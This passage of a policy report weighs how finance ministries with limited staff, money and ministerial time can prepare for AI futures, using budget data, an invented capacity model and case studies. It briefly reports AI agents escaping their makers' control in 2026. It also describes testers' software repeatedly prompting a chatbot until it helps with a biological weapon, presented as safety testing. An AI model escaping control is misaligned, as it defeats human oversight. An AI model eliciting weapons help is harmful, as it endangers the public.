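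Their main evidence comes from budgets. They took American federal spending since 1947 in about 60 categories, corrected it for inflation and calculated how much each category changed from year to year. If officials had adjusted each programme in response to many small pieces of news, the changes should have formed roughly a bell curve. The actual distribution had a much taller peak, because most programmes hardly changed in most years, and much fatter tails, because huge changes were far more common than a bell curve predicts. Moderate changes were rare. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in several other Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. In most of them, increases were more abrupt than cuts.

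A 2003 study by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen also supports the idea that the difficulty of making decisions causes the pattern. It found that the pattern was more extreme for activities that need more people to agree. Congressional hearings, which a committee can arrange fairly easily, followed events more smoothly than budgets did.

A big jump in a budget does not prove that leaders overreacted. Suppose a problem calls for 5% more spending every year, but ministers review it only once every eight years. They will leave spending unchanged for seven years and then raise it by 48%, which is exactly what the problem requires by then. Wars and recessions also cause sudden changes, for reasons other than limited attention. The budget data are good evidence that governments respond in bursts but weaker evidence that the bursts are too large, and they cannot be used to predict when a particular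 subject will get one.

If the theory is right, the finance ministry should expect very little money for AI preparation for years, and then more than it can spend well. The American centre that tests AI models may soon get such an increase. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee approved a bill that would allow $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the proposal, admitting that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

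John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains what determines when policy changes, drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. It argues that problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently. Specialists work on solutions for years whether or not anyone wants them. Policy changes when a pressing problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window closes quickly, often because leaders feel they have dealt with the matter or because another crisis replaces it. Leicht's advice to bet on one narrow prediction is a way to prepare for such a window.

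Political interest in AI safety has already risen and faded once. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone compares Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025. The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president said there that he had not come to talk about safety. Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, recommends drafting regulation that has no chance of passing today so that it is ready when an incident revives interest.

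Interest returned in Britain in November 2026. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026), records the prime minister, Burnham, telling a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said that some leaders of AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene. A solution was already available, since Byrne and his colleagues had published a report on AI safety a fortnight before. Byrne thought Burnham's principles echoed that report. He stands to benefit from saying so, but a problem and a solution arriving together is the kind of coincidence that Kingdon described.

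### Why preparation wins few votes

A politician who prepares for a disaster spends money now, and if the preparation works, voters never see the damage it prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. The president's party did better in counties that had received more disaster relief. Spending on preparedness made no detectable difference to the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented about $15 of future damage.

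If each euro spent on preparedness prevents €15 of damage, a finance minister who cuts €10 million from preparedness exposes the country to €150 million of damage. Most of it will probably happen under a later government, which may even gain votes by paying for the repairs.

The $15 figure is rough because damage varies widely from year to year and one large hurricane can change the average. The link between relief and votes is also hard to interpret, since presidents can send help to places where they need support. Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that competitive states received about twice as many presidential disaster declarations as uncompetitive ones, and he estimated that each declaration was worth about one percentage point of the state's vote.

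Studies elsewhere suggest that voters reward disaster relief, but only temporarily. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that the German government's generous response to the Elbe flood of 2002, shortly before an election, raised the governing party's vote by about seven percentage points in the flooded areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009. Voters also seem to notice who acted. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that when an American president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

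Healy and Malhotra blame short-sighted voters, but Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed in a 2019 theoretical paper that sensible voters might also give politicians little credit for preparation. Voters often cannot tell whether a politician is paying for a flood wall because the town needs one or to benefit a friend who builds them. After a flood, everyone can see that the town needs help. If Gailmard and Patty are right, a government can earn some credit for preparation by letting an independent body show that the danger is real, but would gain little by simply reminding voters of the future.

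The difficulty is greater for AI because the public has never experienced the disasters in question. In Clark's essay, the policymaker takes the advice and helps prevent or delay a catastrophe that most people never knew about. Only a minority of those who did know had expected it to happen. The advisers then return to explain that the steps taken were the minimum and that the danger has since grown.

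Whittlestone suggests looking for measures that both reduce the risks from AI and serve a purpose politicians already have, as long as that purpose is genuine. The finance ministry's faster benefits system is one, because people who receive their first payment in one week instead of five will notice before the next election.

### The offices that would respond to AI

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest government bodies that test advanced AI for dangerous abilities. It had roughly 100 employees in May, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and £360 million of government backing. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus staff in policy, operations and strategy. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News'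 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of about $80 million (£60 million) a year.

Hiring probably limits the institute more than money does. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and some turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to work there. Paying 100 people the maximum would cost £14.5 million, about a quarter of the yearly budget. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), roughly two years' spending at the present rate. The extra money can buy computing power quickly, but finding experts willing to accept the pay will take longer.

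The institute's work is growing at least as fast as its budget. When Burnham called for international limits on AI on 30 November, he gave the institute several new tasks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, offer AI companies independent evaluations, and make its expertise available to other countries. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute cannot compel companies to do anything, and The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained.

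The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its main problem this year has been leadership. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. It has stopped publishing its findings on how safe AI systems are, and Congress began asking why in August. If Gailmard and Patty are right, the halt in publishing also removes one of the few ways to show voters that spending on AI safety is justified.

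Several senior officials now share control of the centre. The commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to report to those two officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others, ABC News reports, think that moving closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, because a small office that moves closer to senior officials gets more of their attention but usually loses some independence.

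The European Union's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Unlike the British institute, it can demand information from companies. By the European Commission's count, the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them support research and industry instead of enforcing the law. Its budget is not directly comparable with the institute's because the office is part of a Commission department.

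The British government's October package also showed which futures it takes most seriously. The package included £165 million against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, but £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Attacks are easier to plan for than mass unemployment, and there are experts who know which defences to buy. But a finance ministry that expects its greatest losses to come from unemployment would find only a small part of this spending useful.

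Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It should help with decisions that affect several departments, such as whether to spend on cyber defence or on benefits. But if it met monthly and took three items each time, it could consider only 36 a year, fewer than a third of the 120 reports in the example, and Burnham would have to take the time he spent there from other work.

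### A law that ran ahead of its enforcers

Legislators can quickly pass a duty that thousands of officials then have to enforce. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

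Several of the preparations that enforcement depended on were late. The 27 member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise companies, and many missed the deadline. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. If the duties had started on time, companies would have had to obey rules that nobody had fully explained, and in some countries no authority could have checked whether they did.

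Political pressure contributed to the delay, along with limited capacity. European companies had complained about the cost of the Act, and governments worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Even a better-staffed Commission might have postponed the high-risk duties. But the duties for makers of general-purpose models, which involve few companies and one supervising office, had started as planned a year earlier. Those duties also had opponents in industry, so the high-risk rules were probably delayed partly because they needed so many authorities and standards.

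The correction also used up capacity. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and officials, ministers and members of the European Parliament spent eight months renegotiating the dates. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 lost some of the benefit of being early. A finance ministry that writes a law for the distant future should therefore count the officials needed to apply it, and ask its parliament to make the start date depend on having them in place.

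### Whether capacity can grow

Crises enlarge a government's capacity, sometimes within weeks. The British government says AI tools probably helped the attackers who recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget that autumn had added £500 million for testing AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review.

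With emergency money, a government can hire consultants and rent computers in a month, but building a team of specialists takes much longer. The three reviews after the attack probably need many of the same specialists, who would also have to repair the defences. The AI Security Institute took nearly three years to reach roughly 100 staff. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. A government could not have created a team able to do that by the end of the month, however much money it offered in April.

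A crisis does not always lead a government to expand the right office. AI agents escaped their makers' control in the summer of 2026, yet the American AI testing centre still had no permanent director in November. President Trump had meanwhile asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration had not said how it would check that they complied.

Delegation saves ministers' time without a crisis. In the example, departments could run all 120 reviews themselves and send ministers only those that need a decision. If one in five does, 24 reports reach the committee and fit into its 26 slots. The weakness is that officials decide what counts as routine. British officials thought their influenza strategy needed only a "refresh" in 2018 and 2019, so under this rule the plan that failed in 2020 would not have reached a minister. The committee could use its two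 remaining slots to hear randomly chosen reports that departments had marked as routine, so departments would have to prepare every report as if a minister might read it.

Officials also need permission to act on the problems delegated to them. An official who may close a hacked payment system but must ask a minister before spending €5 million on a replacement will have to wait for an answer during the emergency. Ministers can set such limits in advance, using a single agenda slot. They cannot easily delegate choices between departments. A benefits office and a cyber defence team may both need the same 20 engineers, and only somebody senior to both can decide who gets them.

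AI may itself increase a government's capacity. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the American government needs AI tools to cope with the problems AI will cause, because these may be technically complex and arrive quickly. She lists tasks such as monitoring export controls, testing new models and finding compromises between groups that disagree about a law. The British testers already rely on automation. When a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, their software sends it thousands of varied requests until it complies, which a team of four could not do by hand.

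Governments have been slow to adopt such tools. Vaintrob blames a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, legal requirements, and the fact that officials risk more by trying something new than they gain if it works. She reports that in early 2025 the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, and private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. Use has grown since then, but most of the obstacles she names would slow any new technology.

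Tools that speed up only the departments would make the queue longer. If AI let officials write twice as many readiness reports, there would be 240 reports for the same 78 slots. To save ministers' time, the software would have to combine the reports, for example by turning six departments' quarterly returns into one page on where they conflict. Ministers would then depend on the software's choice of what to leave out. If the page was about regulating AI companies, they would also depend on a product made by one of those companies. Vaintrob warns that companies could use their position as suppliers to escape oversight, and recommends that governments employ enough experts to test the systems they buy.

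She thinks the most dangerous course is to adopt AI slowly now, then rush to adopt it after a disaster, when officials have no time for testing and the systems are more powerful. As a precaution, she proposes emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow at short notice. A finance ministry that wants such help in a crisis has to arrange the contracts, security checks and data access beforehand, while its ministers still have time to approve them.

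## What it costs to hedge across many scenarios

A contract for emergency AI experts helps in a crisis only if the government has renewed it every year. Most preparation needs similar upkeep, so hedging takes money and senior people's time even after the first purchase. It can also leave a country with rules that do harm in scenarios they weren't written for. And if officials warn of a danger that never comes, fewer people may believe them next time.

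After the referendum of June 2016, British departments had to plan for leaving the European Union both with an agreement and without one. The leaving date also moved, from 29 March 2019 to 12 April, then to 31 October and finally to 31 January 2020. According to the National Audit Office's *The cost of EU Exit preparations* (2020), departments had spent at least £4.4 billion on the preparations, and more than 22,000 staff were working on them at the peak in October 2019. The Treasury had provided £1.2 billion specifically in case Britain left without an agreement that month, which it did not. Total spending on the preparations was less than 1% of what departments spent in those years, but some had to find part of the money by cutting other work. The Foreign Office, for instance, asked its front-line directorates to identify savings of 10%.

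The work also took people away from preparing for other dangers. According to the BBC's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, a cross-government group of officials, did not meet in the year to November 2019 because its members were planning for a no-deal Brexit. Almost 20 streams of pandemic work in the health department slowed, paused or stopped, including plans to prepare care homes for a severe influenza pandemic. COVID-19 appeared in December 2019. Michael Gove, a cabinet minister at the time, argued that the Brexit work had also increased staffing. Hallett found the influenza strategy itself flawed, so finishing all this work might not have helped much, though the care home plans probably would have.

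### A budget of 12 units

A simple model with invented numbers shows how such limits affect the choice between hedging and concentrating. Suppose the finance ministry faces eight equally likely futures, one of which will happen. It has 12 units of capacity, each a fixed amount of staff, money and senior time. Preparing for one future takes 4 units, and using fewer achieves nothing, as with a retraining scheme that cannot support its trainees. If the ministry has prepared for the future that happens, it averts a loss of 100.

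The ministry could spread its capacity evenly across the eight futures, prepare fully for three of them, or build a shared capability such as a faster benefits office. The shared capability takes 6 units of capacity and averts 40 in six of the futures, which leaves enough to prepare fully for one of the other two. The ministry could also use 4 units for monitoring and keep 8 in reserve until it can tell which future is coming.

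| Plan | Calculation | Average loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 1.5 units for each future | Every future gets less than 4 units | 0 |
| Full preparation for three futures | 3/8 × 100 | 37.5 |
| Shared capability, plus full preparation for one future it misses | 6/8 × 40 + 1/8 × 100 | 42.5 |
| Monitoring, with the rest in reserve | 100 × chance that the sign comes in time | 42.5 if that chance is 42.5% |

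Spreading capacity evenly across the scenarios does no good in any of them, though it looks the most cautious because it neglects none. Monitoring is the best plan if the chance of a timely sign is above 42.5%. Past crises give some idea of how high that chance is.

The ministry could improve the monitoring plan further, because a response takes only 4 of the 8 units in reserve. If it used the other 4 to prepare for one future, it would avert 12.5 + 87.5q on average, where q is the chance that the sign comes in time. This averts more than the shared capability when q is above about 34%. But a ministry that keeps all 8 units in reserve can respond to one false alarm and still deal with the real danger.

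### The minimum useful effort

These results depend most on how many units it takes to prepare for each future, which is 4 here. If it took only 1.5, the ministry could prepare for all eight futures and would not have to choose. The next table changes only the number of units each future requires.

| Units needed for one future | Full preparation for as many as possible | Shared capability, plus full preparation where affordable | Monitoring is better than both above |
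|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 55% |
| 4 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 42.5% |
| 6 | 25 | 42.5 | 42.5% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 30 | 30% |

The case for waiting gets stronger as responses become more demanding, because the ministry can prepare fewer of them in advance. But if each response requires 9 units, there is no longer a case for waiting, because the 8 units in reserve would not be enough for even one.

The even spread is a reasonable plan if partial effort gives partial results. If each unit up to the fourth averts a loss of 25, the even spread averts 37.5 in every future. That is the same average as full preparation for three futures, but without the risk of averting nothing. If the first units do the most good, and the benefit rises with the square root of the effort so that a quarter of the effort averts half the loss, the even spread averts about 61. Spreading therefore beats preparing fully for three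 futures if the first 37.5% of the effort would prevent more than 37.5% of the loss.

The shared capability is only slightly better than full preparation for three futures. The two would tie if the shared capability worked in five futures instead of six, and it would do worse if it averted less than about 33 in each of the six. British planners who believed that a country ready for flu was "ready for anything" overestimated how widely their preparations would work.

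Assuming that all eight futures are equally likely also favours hedging. Suppose a forecaster could show that three of them each had a 20% chance and that the other five shared the remaining 40%. Preparing for those three would avert 60 on average, while the best plan with the shared capability would avert about 49. Better forecasts would therefore help a ministry that concentrates on a few futures, even if they only separated likely futures from unlikely ones.

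The loss of 100 is also invented, and a real ministry would have to estimate the loss for each future. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to start. The American government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. A ministry would then know how much it could lose in a given disaster, but not how likely the disaster is.

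Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give another reason not to prepare for everything. In their example, two catastrophes are certain to come, and each would halve a society's consumption. Averting either costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. People would give up to 40% to avert one, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But averting one leaves them poorer, which makes a further sacrifice hurt more. They would then give up only 33% to avert the other, so they do best by averting exactly one. With three catastrophes, it can even be best to avert the two smaller ones and accept the most serious.

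This reasoning applies to projects that are large compared with the economy, or to many small ones that add up to something large, so it does not apply to a finance ministry's single retraining scheme. But ministers' time is much scarcer than national income, so eight programmes that are each justified on their own can together be more than the cabinet can run.

### Manski's case for diversifying

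Charles Manski, the economist who defends minimax regret, seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009). He imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everybody and kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments, but nobody knows which one works, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone will live or everyone will die. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half will survive. Manski thinks either choice is defensible. But if some people fall ill later, the case for dividing the first patients becomes much stronger, because the agency will learn which treatment works and can save everyone in the later group.

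Under the minimax regret rule, a planner dividing a population between treatments A and B should give B to a share of people equal to M(B) / (M(A) + M(B)), where M(A) is the most by which A could turn out better than B, and M(B) is the most by which B could turn out better than A.

Suppose 6,000 accountants lose their jobs. The ministry knows from experience that its ordinary job-search help gets 50% of people back to work within a year. A new retraining course might get anywhere between 30% and 90% back to work. Job-search help could be better by at most 20 percentage points, and the course by at most 40. To keep its largest possible regret, the number of jobs missed by not making the best choice, as small as it can, the ministry should send 40/(20 + 40), or two thirds, of the accountants on the course. If the course does as badly as possible, the 4,000 people on it will find 800 fewer jobs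 than they would have with job-search help. If it does as well as possible, the other 2,000 will miss out on 800 jobs. The largest regret would be 1,200 jobs if everyone took the course and 2,400 if nobody did.

Manski would repeat the calculation as results come in. In his example, a school district tries out a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Pupils complete 2.7 grades on average without the programme, and at first the district knows only that the average with it must lie between 0 and 4. The rule gives the programme to 32.5% of pupils. As the district learns how those pupils progress, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%, once it is clear that pupils in the programme complete 3.1 grades on average.

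Manski's planner divides people between options. Each accountant gets a complete course or complete job-search help, so every additional person on the better option adds to the result. The ministry in the budget model divides its budget, and when it spreads 12 units over eight futures, its response to each is incomplete. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, shows that minimax regret still recommends diversifying when benefits rise unevenly, provided they rise continuously. His result does not cover the budget model, where the benefit jumps from 0 to 100 at the fourth unit.

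Minimax regret doesn't help the ministry choose there, because every plan that commits the capacity in advance leaves at least one future in which the ministry averts nothing and has a regret of 100. An official who looked only at the largest regret would rate the even spread as highly as the plan that averts 42.5 on average. To reject the even spread, the official also has to rule out any plan that another plan matches or beats in every future.

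Dividing people between treatments can also be impossible or unacceptable. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions. A government could apply different rules to different households, but they would all live with the same climate. Similarly, a safety rule that covered half of a country's AI companies would not protect anyone from a dangerous model released by the other half. Some people object that treating equals differently is unfair. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, and that societies already accept random selection for tax audits and jury service.

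The x-pox case also suggests a way around the minimum useful effort. Each patient takes one treatment and so cannot hedge, but a community can. Similarly, a country with 12 units can prepare fully for only three of the eight futures, but three such countries have 36 units, more than the 32 needed to prepare for all eight. If each prepared for different futures and they shared the results, all three would be ready for any of the eight. This could work for methods of testing AI models or for software that repairs security flaws. It would not work for benefits offices, and a country in a crisis may refuse to share what it has.

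### The Tamiflu stockpile

In 2005 fear of bird flu led the British health secretary to order enough of the antiviral drug Tamiflu for a quarter of the population. According to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), the health department bought almost 40 million units for £424 million between the financial years 2006–07 and 2012–13. From 2009–10 onwards people used 2.4 million units, mostly during the mild swine flu pandemic, and the department wrote off 10 million, about four times as many.

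Most of the loss came from poor record-keeping, not the timing of the pandemic. The department wrote off 6.5 million units of Tamiflu, worth £74 million, because the health service had not kept proper records of how it had stored the drug in 2009–10. The department also paid £136 million for Relenza, a similar drug, in case a new strain resisted Tamiflu.

A stockpile bought as insurance can be worth its cost even if most of it is never used. The department's 2008 business case put the net benefit of its full package of drugs and vaccines at £10.5 billion to £32.4 billion a year in the worst case, and the benefits exceeded the costs even if a pandemic came only once a century. But the calculation assumed that antivirals would prevent 40 to 50% of hospital admissions and deaths, although a Cabinet Office review had found no published evidence that they prevented deaths. In 2012 an independent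 review of the trials by the Cochrane Collaboration found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 21 hours, but found no evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. A parliamentary committee later concluded that the size of the stockpile was based on judgement instead of evidence. UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* records the committee's advice to review that size before spending more on maintaining the stockpile.

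The business case also shows that partial preparation can be worthwhile when the first units provide most of the benefit, the reverse of the budget model. Doubling the stock to cover half the population added little benefit in the worst case and none in milder ones, because the department assumed doctors would treat the people at highest risk first. The auditors thought this assumption optimistic, since doctors in a pandemic might not be able to identify or reach those people first. They accepted any stock covering between 25 and 50% of the population as worth its cost.

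A ministry can expect the same pattern when it can split a response into parts and give the first parts to those who need them most. For example, if it can afford to support only a fifth of the people who lose their jobs to AI, it can pay those without savings. It cannot split a new computer system for paying benefits, because the system cannot make payments until it is complete.

The American government has concentrated its spending on emergency medicines on a few threats while also stocking medicines for many others. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* reports that three quarters of the money committed to medicines between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 funds, went to anthrax and smallpox. The GAO, which audits spending for Congress, found that the stockpile held most of the recommended types of medicine, but often not in the recommended quantities,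 because the budget was too small. Smaller quantities are more useful for some medicines than for others, since half the recommended stock of an antibiotic still saves the people who receive it, while half the recommended stock of a vaccine may be too little to stop an outbreak.

### Upkeep and being early

The first Tamiflu purchases had a shelf life of five years, so the department had to replace about a fifth of the stock every year to maintain it. Its business case assumed one pandemic every 33 years, so it would buy the whole stock six or seven times for each pandemic. Later batches lasted seven years, which lowers that to fewer than five times, and Relenza lasts ten years.

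Upkeep in the budget model is slightly more expensive, at 1 unit a year for something that cost 4. A ministry that is ready five years too early therefore pays 9 units instead of 4, and the extra 5 could have prepared it for another future. The next table assumes that each prepared future needs 1 unit a year, as do the shared capability and the monitoring team, all from the same 12 units.

| Years early | Full preparation for as many as possible | Shared capability, plus full preparation where affordable | Monitoring and reserve |
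|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 100 × chance of a timely sign |
| 1 | 25 | 42.5 | 100 × chance of a timely sign |
| 3 | 12.5 | 30 | 100 × chance of a timely sign |
| 5 | 12.5 | 30 | 0 |

Full preparation becomes unaffordable first, because a ministry ready for three futures must pay for three sets of upkeep. The shared capability stays affordable for longer because one payment maintains it for six futures. Monitoring works well for four years and then fails completely, because by the fifth year the team has used 9 units and the remaining 3 are not enough to prepare for any future. If the team cost half a unit a year, monitoring would work for eight years.

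A ministry with a new budget every year would not run out so abruptly, though it still couldn't spend the units used for upkeep on anything else. It could also let a preparation lapse and rebuild it later. Since upkeep costs 1 unit a year and rebuilding costs 4, this is cheaper whenever the danger is more than four years away. But the ministry would then have to know when to start rebuilding, so it would depend on the dates that forecasters find hardest to get right. If it got ready by 2027 for AI that replaces office workers and stayed ready until 2050, the expert panel's middle date, it would spend 27 units on that scenario alone, more than twice the whole budget.

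Governments can often make upkeep cheaper. The United States tests ageing drugs in its stockpile and extends their expiry dates if they still work, and the White House reported that each dollar spent on this avoided $22 in replacement costs. Departments can also share stock. HeraldNet's *Anthrax shots are going to waste, GAO reports* describes how the Defense Department and the health department each bought the same anthrax vaccine. More than 520,000 doses, worth $12 million, expired in the health department's stock, although the military gives the vaccine to its personnel. Auditors estimated that the government could waste $100 million a year unless the two departments set up a single inventory. A finance ministry could similarly have the staff who would run emergency payments handle ordinary benefit claims in the meantime.

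Even when upkeep is cheap, someone senior has to keep asking about it. Minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) show that a board overseeing Britain's pandemic medicines repeated its request for a forecast of when stocks would expire, because it was seeing only the current position.

Buying late can waste even more than buying early. Markson (2024), in *DHSC writes off almost £10bn of PPE*, reported that the health department had written off £9.9 billion of the £13.6 billion it spent on masks, gowns and other protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some items were defective or unsuitable, some expired before use, and others lost value when market prices fell. The department later disclosed that COVID-19 antivirals worth £1.25 billion and vaccines worth £527 million had expired (DHSC, 2025). It had bought most of the antivirals from December 2021, when nobody knew how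 severe the new Omicron variant would be, and had bought enough vaccine for its reasonable worst case. These losses are many times larger than those on Tamiflu, but the comparison is rough because officials in 2020 needed the equipment at once and in far greater quantities.

### Rules written for another future

Unlike a drug, which a ministry can let expire, a law remains in force until parliament repeals it, so it can do harm in futures where it isn't needed. The bank rule, for example, costs €30 million even if there is no hidden fault. In the budget model, a rule that averts 100 units of harm in one of the eight futures is worth 12.5 on average. If it does more than about 14 units of harm in each of the other seven, it is not worth having.

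Each rule can do harm in the futures it was not written for, and this harm adds up. Suppose the ministry passes three rules, each of which prevents 100 units of harm in its own future and causes 5 in every other. The harm they cause lowers the average benefit from 37.5 to about 24. A longer list of rules, each justified by its own scenario, could leave the country worse off than if it had passed none, because at most one rule would help in the future that arrives and all the others would do harm. Expiry dates limit this loss, provided parliament does not renew the rules out of habit. Spending on staff and equipment does no harm in the wrong future beyond the money and time it took.

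### False alarms

Officials often fear that if a warning proves wrong, people will ignore the next one. The evidence on this comes mainly from weather forecasting, where false alarms are common enough to study.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting aid. When 38 of the aid's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%), people trusted it less and followed it less often than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, but the difference between the false-alarm rates was also small.

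Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that people in south-eastern American counties with more false tornado alarms were no less likely to take shelter, contrary to earlier research. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. The paper draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in all and reports that 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do when a siren sounds, so the study is weaker evidence of behaviour than the experiment.

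The two results may differ because one response is more of a burden than the other. Going down to the basement takes a few minutes, while a road manager who salts a dry road has wasted money. A finance minister is more like the road manager. A minister who persuades the cabinet to fund emergency payments for layoffs that never come has used up money and political favours, and colleagues will remember. False alarms therefore probably affect ministers more than people sheltering from tornadoes, though ministers receive too few warnings of this kind for anyone to measure the effect in the same way.

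The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act beforehand. It recommends that agencies be open with the public, which can preserve trust in both the message and the messenger. One way is to state the probability. If American officials had published their advisers' private odds of a swine flu epidemic in 1976, fewer people would have been surprised when none came, and health officials would have had less to explain.

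Lost trust can change which plan the ministry should choose. Suppose a warning sign has a 50% chance of coming in time, so monitoring averts 50 on average, compared with 42.5 for the shared capability. If an earlier false alarm has made ministers 15% less likely to act on a genuine sign, monitoring also averts only 42.5. Each response to a false alarm also costs the ministry 4 units. Setting its triggers lower would catch more real dangers but raise more false alarms, and two of those would empty its reserve.

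## Whether early signs arrive in time and governments act on them

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk acting too early or too late, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that after a sudden leap in AI's abilities it might no longer be possible to limit the harm.

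Evidence also depends on somebody looking for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer and the climate before anyone could detect it, and that people checked because of those predictions. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer. A British team reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to phase the gases down in 1987. A forecast can therefore be useful even if nobody acts on it at first, because officials can use it to decide what to measure.

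In the budget model, keeping capacity in reserve was the finance ministry's best plan only if the chance of a timely sign was above 42.5%. A sign helps only if it appears early enough for the response to be ready and somebody with authority acts on it. If signs come early enough 60% of the time and ministers act on half of those, the chance of both is 30%, and the ministry should build the shared capability instead.

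### Job losses

Firms usually stop recruiting before they dismiss people, so the first sign of AI replacing office workers would probably be fewer jobs for beginners, which payroll companies and statistics offices can detect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this sign in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the exposed occupations had not fallen in the same way.

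Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported a less alarming result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. Both studies may be right, since a firm can stop hiring graduates without changing the pay of its existing staff. The evidence was still mixed in early 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the main visible change was lower demand for some work, such as writing and translation.

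The American decline began in late 2022, but the study did not appear until August 2025, so an official who relied on published research would have learned of it almost three years late. A ministry with access to monthly payroll records could have seen the decline much sooner, though it might not have known the cause.

The national unemployment rate would miss more. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted measures because the effects are likely to be uneven. Suppose a country with a labour force of 10 million has 300,000 clerical workers, and a third of them lose their jobs. If none of them finds work, unemployment rises from 5% to 6%. That would badly hurt clerical workers and the towns where they live, but unemployment would still be well below a 10% trigger.

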